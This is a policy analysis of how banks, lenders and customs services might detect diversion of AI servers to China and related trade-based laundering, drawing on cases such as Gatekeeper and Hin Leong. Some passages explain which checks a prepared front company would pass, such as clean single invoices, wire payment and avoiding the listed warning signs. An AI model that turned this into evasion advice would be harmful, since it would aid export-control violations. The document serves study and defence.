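Singapore's banks began building a shared registry after several commodity traders collapsed in 2020. The largest, Hin Leong, owed about $3.85 billion. Banks had lent against cargoes that didn't exist or that other lenders had already financed. That October, DBS and Standard Chartered announced the registry with 12 other banks. A similar system had been running in India since 2018.

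Such a registry can compare invoices without storing them:

1. A bank takes details from an invoice, such as its number, date, amount and seller.
2. Software turns them into a code of fixed length. The same details always produce the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the details.
3. The bank sends the code to the registry, which looks for a match.
4. If another bank has already sent the same code, the registry alerts the second bank before it lends.

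If a fraudster changes one digit of the invoice number, the code changes completely. A registry can partly solve this by making several codes from different details, such as the seller's name and the waybill number. For AI servers, banks could also submit codes for the serial numbers. Three invoices for the same 100 servers would then produce 300 entries but only 100 different codes, even if the invoice numbers differed.

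It is hard to say how much fraud these systems have prevented, because Singapore's banks don't appear to have published a count of duplicates, and some fraudsters may have stopped trying or moved to lenders outside the registry. An article summarised in ICC's *Trade Finance News* in 2026 still listed duplicate invoicing among the industry's problems. When the US car-parts maker First Brands filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, its lenders were asking whether it had raised money on the same invoices more than once.

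A registry that checks for duplicate invoices can help catch a launderer who reuses the papers from a real hardware shipment, but public accounts of the diversion cases don't describe anyone doing that. A covert buyer who buys 32 servers and pays for them once creates no duplicate, so the invoice would pass the registry's check even if the servers were already on their way to Shenzhen.

### Would a covert buyer use a letter of credit?

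A company laundering money through hardware purchases would probably avoid a letter of credit if it had another choice. A letter of credit costs money, takes time and leaves at least two banks with records of the purchase. According to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), only about 20% of world trade involves trade finance, so avoiding it doesn't look unusual. Sellers of AI servers can also demand payment in advance, which removes their main reason for wanting a bank's promise to pay.

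In the known cases, Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions allegedly received their money by wire, and public accounts of their purchases don't mention letters of credit. This is limited evidence that such buyers avoid letters of credit, because those who used them successfully might never have been caught. But banks and authorities that contributed to the FATF and Egmont Group study similarly saw laundering most often in open account and documentary collection transactions.

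A covert buyer might still need a letter of credit if it didn't trust the seller. A company that sends $9.6 million in advance to an unfamiliar reseller may never receive its servers, and it can't easily go to the police if it planned to smuggle them. With a letter of credit, the reseller doesn't get paid until it presents evidence of shipment. A buyer without enough cash may also need a bank's support.

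### Lenders and leasing companies

Real data-centre companies often borrow to buy their hardware. In August 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia accelerators as security. Such a lender cares about the goods themselves, because it may have to seize and sell them.

Before releasing the money, an equipment lender can ask for the purchase contract, the data centre's lease, its electricity supply agreement and its contracts with customers. Lenders commonly keep a list of the equipment, require insurance and reserve the right to inspect it. In the United States, they register their claim on the equipment in a public record that investigators can search. A leasing company buys the servers itself and rents them to the operator, usually on terms that forbid moving them without permission.

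These checks would have been hard for Flying Tiger to pass, since it allegedly had a price quotation instead of a lease and a room without enough electricity for 130 servers. But its distributor, Albatron, provided the money in that case by paying Super Micro in advance, and public accounts don't describe Albatron inspecting the room. A company that lends for a few weeks until its customer pays has less reason to inspect the room than one that will depend on the servers for four years.

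A long-term lender can also check whether the servers are earning money. One hundred B300 servers contain 800 accelerators, which would bring in about $28 million a year if customers rented them continuously at an assumed $4 an hour each. If the borrower has no customers but makes every loan payment on time, the money must be coming from somewhere else, and the lender can ask to see the account it comes from.

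The lender may not want to ask, though, because it loses money when a borrower defaults, and a covert buyer with plenty of cash won't default. Its inspector may visit once, see working servers and not return. A lender also has no financial reason to object if the servers stay in Malaysia and a Chinese company rents them over the internet, since the rent helps repay the loan.

Nvidia's revenue-sharing offers to cloud companies could produce better evidence. A manufacturer that takes a share of its customers' revenue needs regular revenue figures from them, and it already knows which accelerators it sold them. If it compared the two, it could notice a customer that had bought thousands of accelerators but was renting out only a few hundred.

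## Checks when a bank sees only the payment

If the Norwegian front company pays the Dutch reseller the $9.6 million by wire instead of by letter of credit, no bank receives an invoice or a waybill. The banks have only the payment message, what they already know about their own customers, and whatever those customers tell them when asked.

### What a payment message contains

In November 2025, banks finished moving international payments to the ISO 20022 message format, which has separate fields for details that older messages often combined. The Bank for International Settlements' *Harmonised ISO 20022 data requirements for enhancing cross-border payments* (2026) sets out what banks should put in these fields. The requirements are voluntary, and about 13% of the systems that settle large payments already followed them.

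Under FATF's Recommendation 16, countries should require some of the information for international transfers above a threshold of at most $1,000 or €1,000. FATF revised the recommendation in 2025 and expects countries to apply the new version in full by the end of 2030, according to its *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*.

| Information | Is it in the message? |
| --- | --- |
| Payer's name, address and account | Yes, and the payer's bank must verify them |
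| Payee's name, account, town and country | Yes, but the payer's bank doesn't have to verify them |
| An official identifier for each company | Under the new version, if the company has one |
| Amount, currency and banks involved | Yes |
| Invoice number | If the payer includes it |
| Reason for payment | Sometimes, as a code or a few words |
| Tariff code, model and quantity | Not normally |
| Destination and end user | Not normally |

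A payment message has room for the missing details. The payer can write up to 140 characters of free text, and "32 H200 servers for Oslo, invoice 2041" takes 38. The new format also allows up to 9,000 characters of structured details, enough for a long parts list. But the text is meant to tell the seller which bill the buyer is paying, and an invoice number is enough for that. A covert buyer can also write something false, and the banks have no invoice to compare it with.

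The "ultimate debtor" field in a payment message could expose third-party payments, because it names the party that owes the money when someone else pays. If a Hong Kong leasing company paid for the Norwegian company's servers, it could name the Norwegian company there, and every bank on the route would see both names. A payer with something to hide would leave the field empty, but many honest payers also do so.

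### What each bank could infer

The Norwegian bank knows the most about the buyer. It can see whether the $9.6 million came from customers, a lender or an unknown party, and whether the company has ever made a payment of that size. It can guess from the reseller's name or website that the money is for computers. It can't tell which ones, because $9.6 million could buy 32 H200 servers at $300,000 each, 24 B300 servers at $400,000 each or 2,400 office computers at $4,000 each.

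Because the price is in dollars, the payment will normally pass through a US correspondent bank, where neither company is a customer. The consultancy Projective Group describes not knowing the business purpose of payments as a compliance risk for correspondent banks, whose clients also expect them to be quick. But a correspondent handles payments for many banks. If the Norwegian company used accounts at several banks to buy from several resellers, the correspondent might be the only bank with a record of all the purchases.

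The Dutch bank has the best reason to think the payment is for servers, since its customer, the reseller, sells them. It can ask the reseller for the invoice. But resellers routinely get large payments from new foreign customers, so the bank may see no reason to ask.

Investigators can put these fragments together afterwards. Under the new format, each payment should have a unique reference that stays the same from the first bank to the last, so investigators can use it to ask every bank for its record of the transfer. If the recipient then pays someone else, that payment has a new reference. Fortune Global's payment to Hao Global and Hao Global's payment to Lenovo were separate transfers, and only Hao Global's bank could easily connect them.

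### How transaction monitoring works

Banks handle too many payments for staff to read each one, so software picks out those that look unusual for the customer.

A hypothetical US trading company opens an account in March. In May it receives $3 million from a logistics company in Hong Kong, and three days later it pays $2.94 million to a server vendor in California. The bank's software compares these payments with the company's profile, which the bank built largely from what the company said when it opened the account. The table shows how much the result depends on what the company said. Its thresholds are made up because banks don't publish theirs.

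| | Said it would sell phone accessories | Said it would resell AI servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected monthly income | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Rule: one receipt exceeds five times expected monthly income | Alert (15 times) | No alert (0.6 times) |
| Rule: money arrives from an unexpected country | Alert | No alert, because it expects customers in Asia |
| Rule: 90% of a receipt leaves within five days | Alert (98%) | Alert (98%) |

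A company that describes its business accurately therefore sets off fewer alerts, but it also gives the bank a reason to ask about export licences before opening the account. The rule about money leaving quickly flags the company whether or not the description is accurate, though it will also flag many honest resellers.

An analyst then reviews the alert, usually after the payment has gone through. A quick search might show that the payer is a logistics company. The analyst can ask the customer for its contract with the Hong Kong company, the vendor's invoice, and the address where the servers will run. If the customer says the servers are staying in Texas, the analyst can ask why a company in Hong Kong is paying for them.

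Some US banks may have avoided asking about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money because the law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that banks can ask these questions, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it exists, but not the underlying facts.

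The new message format should also help analysts. Protiviti's *ISO 20022 Compliance Countdown* suggests that banks compare the stated purpose of a payment with the customer's type of business. That would be useful if a property company gave "servers" as the purpose, but for most server payments the customer will probably state only that the payment is for goods.

If the answers don't make sense, the bank files a report. US banks generally have 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. If the customer supplies false but consistent documents, the analyst will probably close the alert.

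In the Gatekeeper case, Hao Global sent Lenovo its deposit on 17 January 2025. If its bank had become suspicious that day and taken the full 30 days to file a report, FinCEN would have received it in mid-February, around the time Hsu was due to collect the first baseboards. But the deposit was less than 3% of the $55.6 million price, so even a slow review could have let the bank refuse to handle most of the money.

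### The Commerce Department's 2024 guidance

In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) told banks how it expected them to avoid financing illegal exports. Its guidance is based on an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from financing or servicing goods covered by US export regulations while knowing that a violation has happened or is going to happen.

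"Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability. The Bureau can infer knowledge if a bank consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

The rule also applies to foreign banks, according to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations* (2024). Since the November 2026 licence rule took effect, a Malaysian bank that knowingly finances an unlicensed delivery of servers within Malaysia could violate US rules, even if no US bank is involved.

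The guidance separates checks by when a bank should make them.

| When | What the Bureau recommends | Effect on an unlisted front company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When opening an account, and regularly afterwards | Compare customers with US export-control lists and with lists of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia | Passes |
| Before making a cross-border payment that is probably for exports | Compare the names and addresses the bank already has with a shorter set of lists | Passes |
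| After the payment | Look for warning signs and resolve them before handling more payments for the same parties | May be caught |

#### Checks before payment

The shorter set covers people who have lost their export privileges, certain foreign military-intelligence users, and some companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that face special licence requirements. These companies include Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing. If one of them orders accelerators in its own name, the bank should hold the payment until it establishes that the export is legal.

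The Bureau doesn't expect banks to ask for extra names just to run this check, so a bank that sees only a payer and a payee can follow the guidance without learning who will use the servers. The Bureau also doesn't expect banks to look for other warning signs before each payment, because they usually won't have enough information. Crowell & Moring contrast this with sanctions, where regulators generally expect banks to block prohibited payments in real time.

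Being on one of the Bureau's lists doesn't by itself bar a company from having a bank account. The Bureau wants banks to treat a listing as a serious risk and find out whether the company exports controlled goods. If so, the bank should ask the company to certify that it has adequate controls. *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (Abdelhady, 2024) notes that the Bureau doesn't expect banks to verify these certificates, but that a false one could help prosecutors later.

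#### Checks after payment

The Bureau singles out four warning signs that may be enough to show a bank knew about a violation:

- The customer refuses to give details such as the end user or the company's owners.
- A name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A company shares an address with certain listed companies, or uses an address that the Bureau has linked to diversion.
- At the last minute, a payment due from a country of concern comes through another country or company instead.

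Public accounts of Hao Global's purchases don't clearly show any of these signs. Hsu gave Lenovo false end users rather than refusing to name one. A well-prepared front company can therefore avoid showing the signs that expose a bank to the most legal risk.

A bank can resolve a warning sign by getting a copy of the export licence from its customer. The Bureau won't confirm to a bank that a licence exists, so the bank can't ask it whether the copy is genuine. The bank can track the application online if the customer shares the application number, and a customer's refusal to share it is another warning sign.

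If the bank can't resolve the problem, the Bureau recommends that it stop handling transactions for those parties, because otherwise the bank risks breaking the rule too. After a bank files a suspicious activity report, the Bureau may also give it facts that establish a violation. The Bureau then expects the bank to stop financing the trade. Investigators may sometimes prefer that the account stay open, because closing it could warn the suspect.

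#### Enforcement

According to Orrick's *Financial Institutions Face Greater Export Controls Compliance Risk Under New BIS Guidance* (2024), the Bureau hadn't usually tried to hold banks liable under General Prohibition 10 before the guidance. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Releases Six-Page Guidance Statement to Financial Institutions Regarding Best Practices* (2024) reported that most financial institutions had only basic export-control measures. Some banks have since begun requiring exporters to give details of their exports, according to MassPoint's *BIS Guidance*.

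Six months later, in April 2025, the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Intensifying Focus on Export Control Compliance by Banks* (2025) predicted that the first enforcement action against a bank might come that year. No bank is a defendant in the hardware cases described above.

### Reports with keywords

A US bank that suspects an export violation can add a keyword to its suspicious activity report so that investigators can find the report. FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first of these keywords, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, for exports to Russia and Belarus. Their June 2022 alert listed nearly two dozen warning signs, and a second alert in May 2023 added nine high-priority tariff codes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool*.

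In November 2023, FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the key term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for reports of suspected export-control evasion unrelated to Russia. A bank should use this term when it reports a suspicious payment for servers bound for China. Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023) reports that Matthew Axelrod, then the Bureau's head of export enforcement, said the term would enable more investigations and additions to the Entity List.

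Banks must report suspected use of their services for export-control evasion, according to FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023). This duty applies even if the buyer earned the money honestly.

The 2023 notice already tells banks to scrutinise payments for AI chips and graphics processing units (which include Nvidia's accelerators). There doesn't seem to be a later public notice specifically about AI chips. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* lists none up to September 2025, although FinCEN also sends banks unpublished advisories.

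Several of the notice's warning signs fit the known hardware cases, but a bank that handles only the payment can't see all of them.

| Warning sign | Example | Visible from the payment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goods don't fit the buyer's business | Janford Realtor, a property company, allegedly bought accelerators | Partly, from the seller's name |
| The payer is in a place that goods often pass through on their way elsewhere | Fortune Global paid Hao Global from Hong Kong | Yes |
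| The recipient of the goods is a logistics company | ALX allegedly shipped to freight forwarders | No |
| The buyer pays far more than the market price | B300 servers cost $1.1 million in China | No, because the bank doesn't know the model or quantity |
| The payment text names a controlled product | No public example | Yes, if the payer writes it |

A bank could keep a list of companies that sell AI servers and look at new customers who pay them. The bank would then know from the payee's name that a payment might be for restricted hardware, whatever the payer wrote. This would be more useful than searching payment texts for hardware model names, which would mostly find honest buyers.

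### Can banks know what they are paying for?

Banks have usually relied on exporters to follow export controls because, according to Orrick, exporters generally know more than banks about whether the rules cover a product. The Bureau acknowledges this in its guidance.

Axelrod said, "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance*, 2024). Banks therefore have a chance to notice evasion even if they know little about the goods.

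Axelrod's argument is strongest when the exporter is lying. In the Gatekeeper case, the people who knew what was in the boxes allegedly wrote "adapter" on the export papers, so relying on those papers would not have helped a bank. Although it couldn't see the boxes, Hao Global's bank could tell that the money came from China.

The payment may not look like payment for an export. Hao Global's orders looked like domestic purchases to Lenovo's bank. In the Super Micro case, any payment from the eventual Chinese users could have gone through banks with no connection to the United States.

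The rule also gives banks a reason not to ask for invoices. A bank that learns from an invoice that the goods are H200s bound for a suspicious address risks liability if it goes ahead with the payment. Not asking reduces that risk, unless the bank is deliberately avoiding the facts. Abdelhady notes that banks involved in trade finance may face more liability because they have more documents. A clear duty to ask for an invoice, say for any first payment over $1 million to a seller of AI servers, would reduce the advantage of knowing less.

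### US rule changes in 2026

The US government made or proposed several changes to its anti-laundering rules in 2026. Their likely effects on hardware purchases differ widely.

#### Company owners

Morrison Foerster reported that, since 14 August 2026, a rule has permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to FinCEN. They had been temporarily exempt since March 2025. Some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, but only their non-US owners.

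An ownership report from Hao Global would probably not have exposed the scheme. It would presumably have named Hsu, the founder, but not the Chinese companies that provided the money, because they were customers rather than owners.

The exemption is a bigger problem for checking American parents under the November licence rule. Suppose a Malaysian company says it needs no licence because its ultimate parent is in Delaware. The parent doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it, so the Commerce Department can't look for a Chinese owner in FinCEN's records. US banks have long had to ask their own company customers about large shareholders, but the Malaysian company's bank may have no access to the answers.

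#### Records of small transfers

In November 2026 FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers and to cover cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reported that the threshold stays at $3,000 instead of falling to $250.

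The withdrawal makes almost no difference for hardware bought by wire. A single H200 costs about nine times the existing $3,000 threshold. The Norwegian company would have to split its $9.6 million into more than 3,200 transfers to stay below it, and that many payments to one reseller would be far more conspicuous than one large wire.

#### Risk-based checks

The biggest change may come from proposals that would let banks shift effort from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN published its version, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), in April. Three other bank regulators issued matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July.

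Regulators would reserve major penalties for serious or systemic failures in how a bank runs its controls, but could still act against a bank that failed to set up a proper programme, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

For AI hardware, the result would depend on which customers each bank considers risky. A bank could move staff from reviewing routine alerts about small businesses to reviewing new companies that pay server vendors with money from abroad. But it could also rate a US reseller buying from a well-known US supplier as low-risk. Hao Global's purchases might have looked low-risk to a bank that ignored where the money came from.

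Banks would also have to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments. Most of the alerts and analyses that Morrison Foerster lists for the third quarter of 2026 are about fraud, including student aid, health care and investment scams. Unless FinCEN gives AI hardware similar attention, banks will probably put their best analysts on those subjects.

FinCEN proposes that the new rules take effect 12 months after it issues the final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. A final rule issued in December 2026, for example, would take effect in December 2027.

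## Customs records: price filters and comparison of trade statistics

Unlike most banks, customs officers see each consignment's tariff code, declared value, quantity and weight. Analysts can search these records for abnormal prices or compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports. Tax Justice Network's *Trade estimates* lists both among the main approaches to estimating illicit trade.

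### Looking for abnormal prices

The price filter, associated with the finance professor John Zdanowicz, picks out goods whose price is unusual for their tariff code. An analyst divides each consignment's declared value by its quantity to get a unit value. The filter flags the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of unit values under each code, which are those outside the interquartile range.

A training exercise by UNCTAD (2021), the UN's trade and development body, then estimates how much money the low prices could have hidden:

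estimated under-invoicing = (lower quartile − unit value) × quantity

Analysts can do the same sum for prices above the upper quartile.

Suppose seven importers each declare 100 machines under code 8471.50, which covers both ordinary servers and AI servers. The lower and upper quartiles of the seven unit prices are the second lowest and second highest, here $4,000 and $12,000.

| What the crates hold | Declared value per machine | Filter's result | Estimated false value |
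| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refurbished office PCs | $500 | Too low | $350,000 |
| Small office servers | $4,000 | Normal | None |
| Web servers | $5,000 | Normal | None |
| Database servers | $7,000 | Normal | None |
| B300 servers, falsely declared as ordinary servers | $9,000 | Normal | None |
| Storage servers | $12,000 | Normal | None |
| B300 servers, honestly declared | $400,000 | Too high | $38.8 million |

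The filter wrongly flags the honest B300 importer because AI servers cost so much more than the other machines under the code. It misses the only false declaration because the declared price of $9,000 is normal for an ordinary server. The servers on that invoice are also worth $400,000 each, so the invoice is $39.1 million too low. The two estimates in the last column add up to $39.15 million, which is close to the right total only by coincidence, since both estimates come from importers who told the truth.

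A price filter based on weight instead of quantity would catch the false declaration. If a packed B300 server weighs 170 kg, a declared value of $9,000 is only $53 per kilogram. That is lower than the value per kilogram of an 8 kg refurbished PC ($63) or of ordinary servers weighing 20 to 35 kg ($200 to $343). The filter would still wrongly flag the honestly declared servers, at about $2,350 per kilogram.

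Nastav (2021), in *Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows*, lists several limits of the method. The bounds come from the same data the analyst is checking, so false prices can shift them. The filter can't distinguish a false price from a legitimate but unusual one, such as a price fixed in a long-term contract, and it misses small differences and false quantities. It also flags about half of all consignments even if no invoice is false, because half of any large set of prices lies outside the interquartile range.

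Nastav recommends applying the filter at the most detailed level of classification. A separate code for servers with accelerators would keep the filter from flagging honest importers of B300 servers, but it wouldn't catch dishonest importers, who would presumably still declare the machines under the code for ordinary servers.

Rapid price changes make price filters less reliable, even within a narrow customs code. In March 2026 Asia's chip exports were 80.7% higher in value than a year earlier but only 28.3% higher in volume, according to Oxford Economics' *Asia Chip Export Index May 2026* (2026). The average value per unit of volume therefore rose by about 41%, partly because buyers wanted more advanced chips. An analyst using the previous year's price bounds would have flagged a lot of legitimate trade.

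The filter makes more sense for choosing what to check than for estimating total illicit trade. De Boyrie, Pak and Zdanowicz (2005) proposed it in *Money laundering and income tax evasion* as a system for selecting transactions to audit and shipments to inspect. An auditor sent to the honest B300 importer can clear up the matter by reading the model name on the invoice, but an analyst who simply adds the $38.8 million to a national estimate of illicit trade would not find the mistake.

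### Comparing two countries' figures

A sale between two countries should appear in both countries' statistics. Exporting countries usually record the value of goods before shipping, while importing countries usually include freight and insurance, so analysts adjust for the difference:

gap = recorded imports ÷ (recorded exports × (1 + f)) − 1

Here *f* is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value. Suppose Taiwan records $1 billion of server exports to Malaysia and shipping adds 1%. Malaysia should record $1.01 billion of imports. If it records only $909 million, the gap is −10%, or $101 million, enough to buy about 250 B300 servers. The Malaysian importers may have understated the price, the Taiwanese exporters may have overstated it, or some of the servers may have gone to another country.

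The result depends heavily on *f*. Researchers have often assumed that *f* is 10%, which is much too high for servers. At an assumed air freight rate of $10 per kilogram, flying a 170 kg server costs $1,700, less than half a percent of a $400,000 price. If Malaysia records exactly the $1.01 billion it should, an analyst who assumes 10% will calculate a gap of −8% and conclude that $90 million is missing.

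#### Honest gaps

Resellers' legitimate markups create gaps between export and import records. In the Norwegian example, the Taiwanese builder might charge the Dutch reseller $280,000 for each of the 32 servers, and the reseller might charge the Norwegian company $300,000. Taiwan would record exports of $8.96 million and Norway would record imports of $9.6 million. The 7% gap, before freight, is the reseller's margin.

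If the Taiwanese exporter ships goods to Norway but names the Netherlands as the destination because the buyer is Dutch, the mismatch in the trade figures looks much worse. Norway records imports from Taiwan with no matching Taiwanese exports, and Taiwan records exports to the Netherlands that never arrived there.

Hubs such as Hong Kong and Singapore cause the same problem on a larger scale. Hong Kong accounts for 11% of world trade in AI-related goods, almost as much as Taiwan's 12%, according to Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade*. Taiwan makes much of what it exports, but most of the goods Hong Kong trades are made elsewhere. A server shipped from Taiwan through Hong Kong can be counted twice in world export figures. The final buyer's country may also record Taiwan as the origin, even though Taiwan recorded Hong Kong as the destination.

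Timing matters most when trade is growing quickly. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs) in April 2025, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). That is about $91 million a day, so a one-day delay at the end of the month could create a gap nearly as large as the one in the example.

If Taiwan classifies baseboards as computer units and Malaysia classifies them as parts, Taiwan's exports seem to go missing under the first code and Malaysia has unexplained imports under the second. Adding the codes together removes these discrepancies but makes it harder to track any one product.

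Researchers at Italy's financial intelligence unit and central bank compared four years of Italian trade figures with those of partner countries. They used a statistical model to allow for shipping costs, language differences, poor reporting and other ordinary causes of gaps between the figures, and treated what the model couldn't explain as a sign of possible false declarations. FATF and Egmont Group report that the unit later linked some of its findings to potentially illicit transactions. An unexplained gap is better evidence than a raw one, but it will still look suspicious if it has an honest cause that the model leaves out, which could easily happen with a sudden boom in AI servers.

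### Can the national estimates be trusted?

Zdanowicz estimated that abnormal pricing moved $278 billion out of the United States and $435 billion into it in 2018. The total was about a sixth of US goods trade that year. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research organisation, compared the figures that 148 developing countries and advanced economies reported for their trade with each other, and estimated that misinvoicing in that trade totalled $0.9 trillion to $1.7 trillion in 2015.

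GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed both figures in 2020 and said that neither measures money laundering. Both include false prices meant to avoid tax, and they generally leave out laundering that needs no false price, such as the black market peso exchange. GAO found methodological limitations in every study it reviewed, and it found no study that set out to estimate trade-based laundering specifically.

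Critics also object that the estimates count ordinary trade as crime. In the best-known dispute, the economist Léonce Ndikumana reported in a 2016 study for UNCTAD that Zambia had recorded $28.9 billion of copper exports to Switzerland over two decades and that Switzerland had no record of receiving them. Critics replied that Swiss trading companies had bought the copper and sent it straight to customers elsewhere. An analyst who knew only that a Dutch company had bought the Norwegian servers could make the same mistake.

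Global Financial Integrity has long answered that its estimates are conservative. If the buyer and seller show both customs services the same false invoice, the figures match and the estimate misses the fraud. Estimates based on goods also leave out false invoices for services. The method does miss these cases, but its total still includes gaps that have legitimate causes. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

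Detected cases are tiny compared with the trillion-dollar estimates. In a recent six-week operation, ten customs services in the Middle East and North Africa found $8.6 million of misinvoiced goods, according to *Protecting Society* (2026) in WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine. Officers can examine only a small share of trade, so this total doesn't disprove the estimates, but it does show a wide gap between them and the cases an investigator could take to court.

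### Matching individual consignments

Comparing two declarations for the same consignment avoids many of the problems with national totals. Officers can ask about one flight's timing or one reseller's margin and don't have to guess the cost of freight.

The Australian investigation into portable electronics shows how useful comparing customs declarations can be. It began in 2017 with a tip from a foreign partner, according to FATF and the Egmont Group. Officers compared the declarations using software and manual checks, then added financial and criminal intelligence to map the network.

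Even if the network had bought devices with all of the AUD 500 million that passed through its Australian accounts from 2014 onwards, the amount would have been less than 0.1% of Australia's goods exports in those years, so national statistics would probably never have revealed it. The officers succeeded because someone had already told them where to look.

The table shows how the method would work for a sale of 100 servers worth $40 million.

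| Scheme | Export declaration | Import declaration | Do the records differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different invoice for each customs service | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| The same false invoice for both | $30 million | $30 million | No |
| A phantom shipment declared only by the exporter | $40 million | None | Yes |
| Real servers that later go on to China | $40 million | $40 million | No |

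The last row describes the most common pattern in the hardware cases. The 50 servers that allegedly went from Taiwan to China through Indonesia could have had accurate records for the first flight. To find the servers, Indonesian officers would have had to compare the import declarations with later exports from Indonesia. They hold both sets of records, so they wouldn't need a foreign partner, but if the second declaration gave a false description, they could match little except the weight.

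Comparing national trade totals would not help with the Gatekeeper shipments to Canada, because the United States has for decades taken its figures for exports to Canada from Canadian import records, so there is no independent US figure to compare. Investigators would need the individual filings, which described the goods as "adapter". If the filings on both sides of the border used that description, comparing them would show no discrepancy.

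### Trade transparency units

Customs services normally can't read each other's declarations. The United States set up the first trade transparency unit in 2004 so that governments on both sides of a sale could compare their records, according to WCO News' *US Trade and Transparency Unit targets global trade-based money laundering schemes*. The unit is part of Homeland Security Investigations and has helped 18 partner countries set up their own.

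GAO's later report, *Countering Illicit Finance and Trade*, describes how the US unit works. Its analysts compare matching import and export records, look for abnormal unit prices, and search suspicious activity reports and other financial data. They can combine the results in one database. For example, if a payment report named a Hong Kong company, an analyst could look for goods the company had received from the United States.

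The unit has about 15 staff. It supported 258 investigations in the 2018 fiscal year and referred 17 leads of its own to investigators the following year. This suggests that it has been more useful for helping with existing cases than for finding new ones.

One reason is that analysts have had to match declarations by hand. The two records of a sale have no shared number and may be in different languages or spell a company's name differently. The unit worked with Johns Hopkins University on "fuzzy matching", in which software looks for pairs of records that agree on enough details to be the same transaction. GAO reported progress with some partner countries but said the software wasn't ready for systematic use.

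The US customs service has more analysts and better targeting software, so it could make better use of the foreign data. But officials said agreements with partner countries prevent the unit from sharing the data with other US agencies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to combat trade-based money laundering need better information sharing, GAO says*.

Another weakness is that most of the partner units are in the Western Hemisphere, where they were set up largely to deal with drug money, while the known routes for diverted AI hardware run through Taiwan, South-East Asia and Hong Kong. For shipments that end in mainland China, investigators would also need Chinese import records, and China has little reason to help the United States enforce export controls against it.

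Canada set up its own unit in 2025. Its analysts start with suspicious transactions in Canadian data and ask the foreign customs service for the matching records, so they do not have to compare every transaction. They also compare a company's trade with how businesses in its sector normally operate. The Canada Border Services Agency says in WCO News that the type of goods alone rarely exposes laundering, and that unusual customers, routes, margins and payments are more revealing.

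That approach could help with goods like the Gatekeeper pallets, some of which went from New York to a freight facility near Toronto and then to Hong Kong. Flying power adapters from New York to Hong Kong through Canada makes little commercial sense, since factories in Asia produce most of the world's supply. An analyst might notice this even if the two countries' declarations agreed.

#### Connecting customs records to bank reports

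US customs officers use software that compares cargo with patterns from earlier cases. Since 2017 the software has also used suspicious activity reports, so a bank's report about a company can affect whether officers inspect that company's goods. Analysts can write their own rules, for example to flag every later shipment from a suspicious exporter.

In the Gatekeeper case, a report about Hao Global's payments might not have led officers to the "adapter" shipments, because the exporter named in the filings was a Colorado company. A rule based on the blank classification field, the Toronto freight address and the word "adapter" would have been more likely to find them, but someone would have had to recognise that pattern first.

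### Machine learning

Customs services have begun to use software that learns such patterns from past inspections. One of the best-documented models is DATE, which Sundong Kim and colleagues published in 2020 after working with the World Customs Organization and Nigeria's customs service. They trained it on several years of import declarations that officers had already checked.

DATE uses decision trees to find combinations of details that often accompany fraud, such as a particular product, origin and low declared price. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each combination. It predicts whether a declaration is false and how much extra tax inspecting the goods would bring in.

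In the test data, 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent. Among the 1% that the model ranked highest, 92.7% were fraudulent, and these accounted for 49.3% of the revenue that officers could have recovered. If officers inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked declarations out of 100,000, they would find 927 fraudulent ones, compared with about 22 if they chose 1,000 at random.

These results would not carry over easily to AI hardware. DATE was trained to find importers who understate values to avoid tax. Many countries charge no duty on servers, so a model that ranks cases by lost revenue would be unlikely to rank a misdescribed server highly.

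Diversion is also much rarer than ordinary customs fraud. Suppose that 100 out of a million export declarations conceal diverted servers. If a model flagged 1% of the declarations and caught half of the diversions, officers would have to inspect 10,000 consignments to find the 50 that contained diverted servers. There are too few public cases to train a model well, and smugglers who read about them would have reason to change their methods.

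Kim and colleagues later studied that last problem. They simulated years of inspections and found that officers did better in the long run if they inspected some consignments for which the model's predictions were uncertain, as well as those it ranked as most suspicious. If officers inspect only consignments that resemble known fraud, the model gets no examples of new kinds. For hardware, this would mean opening some crates of expensive electronics even when nothing looked wrong.

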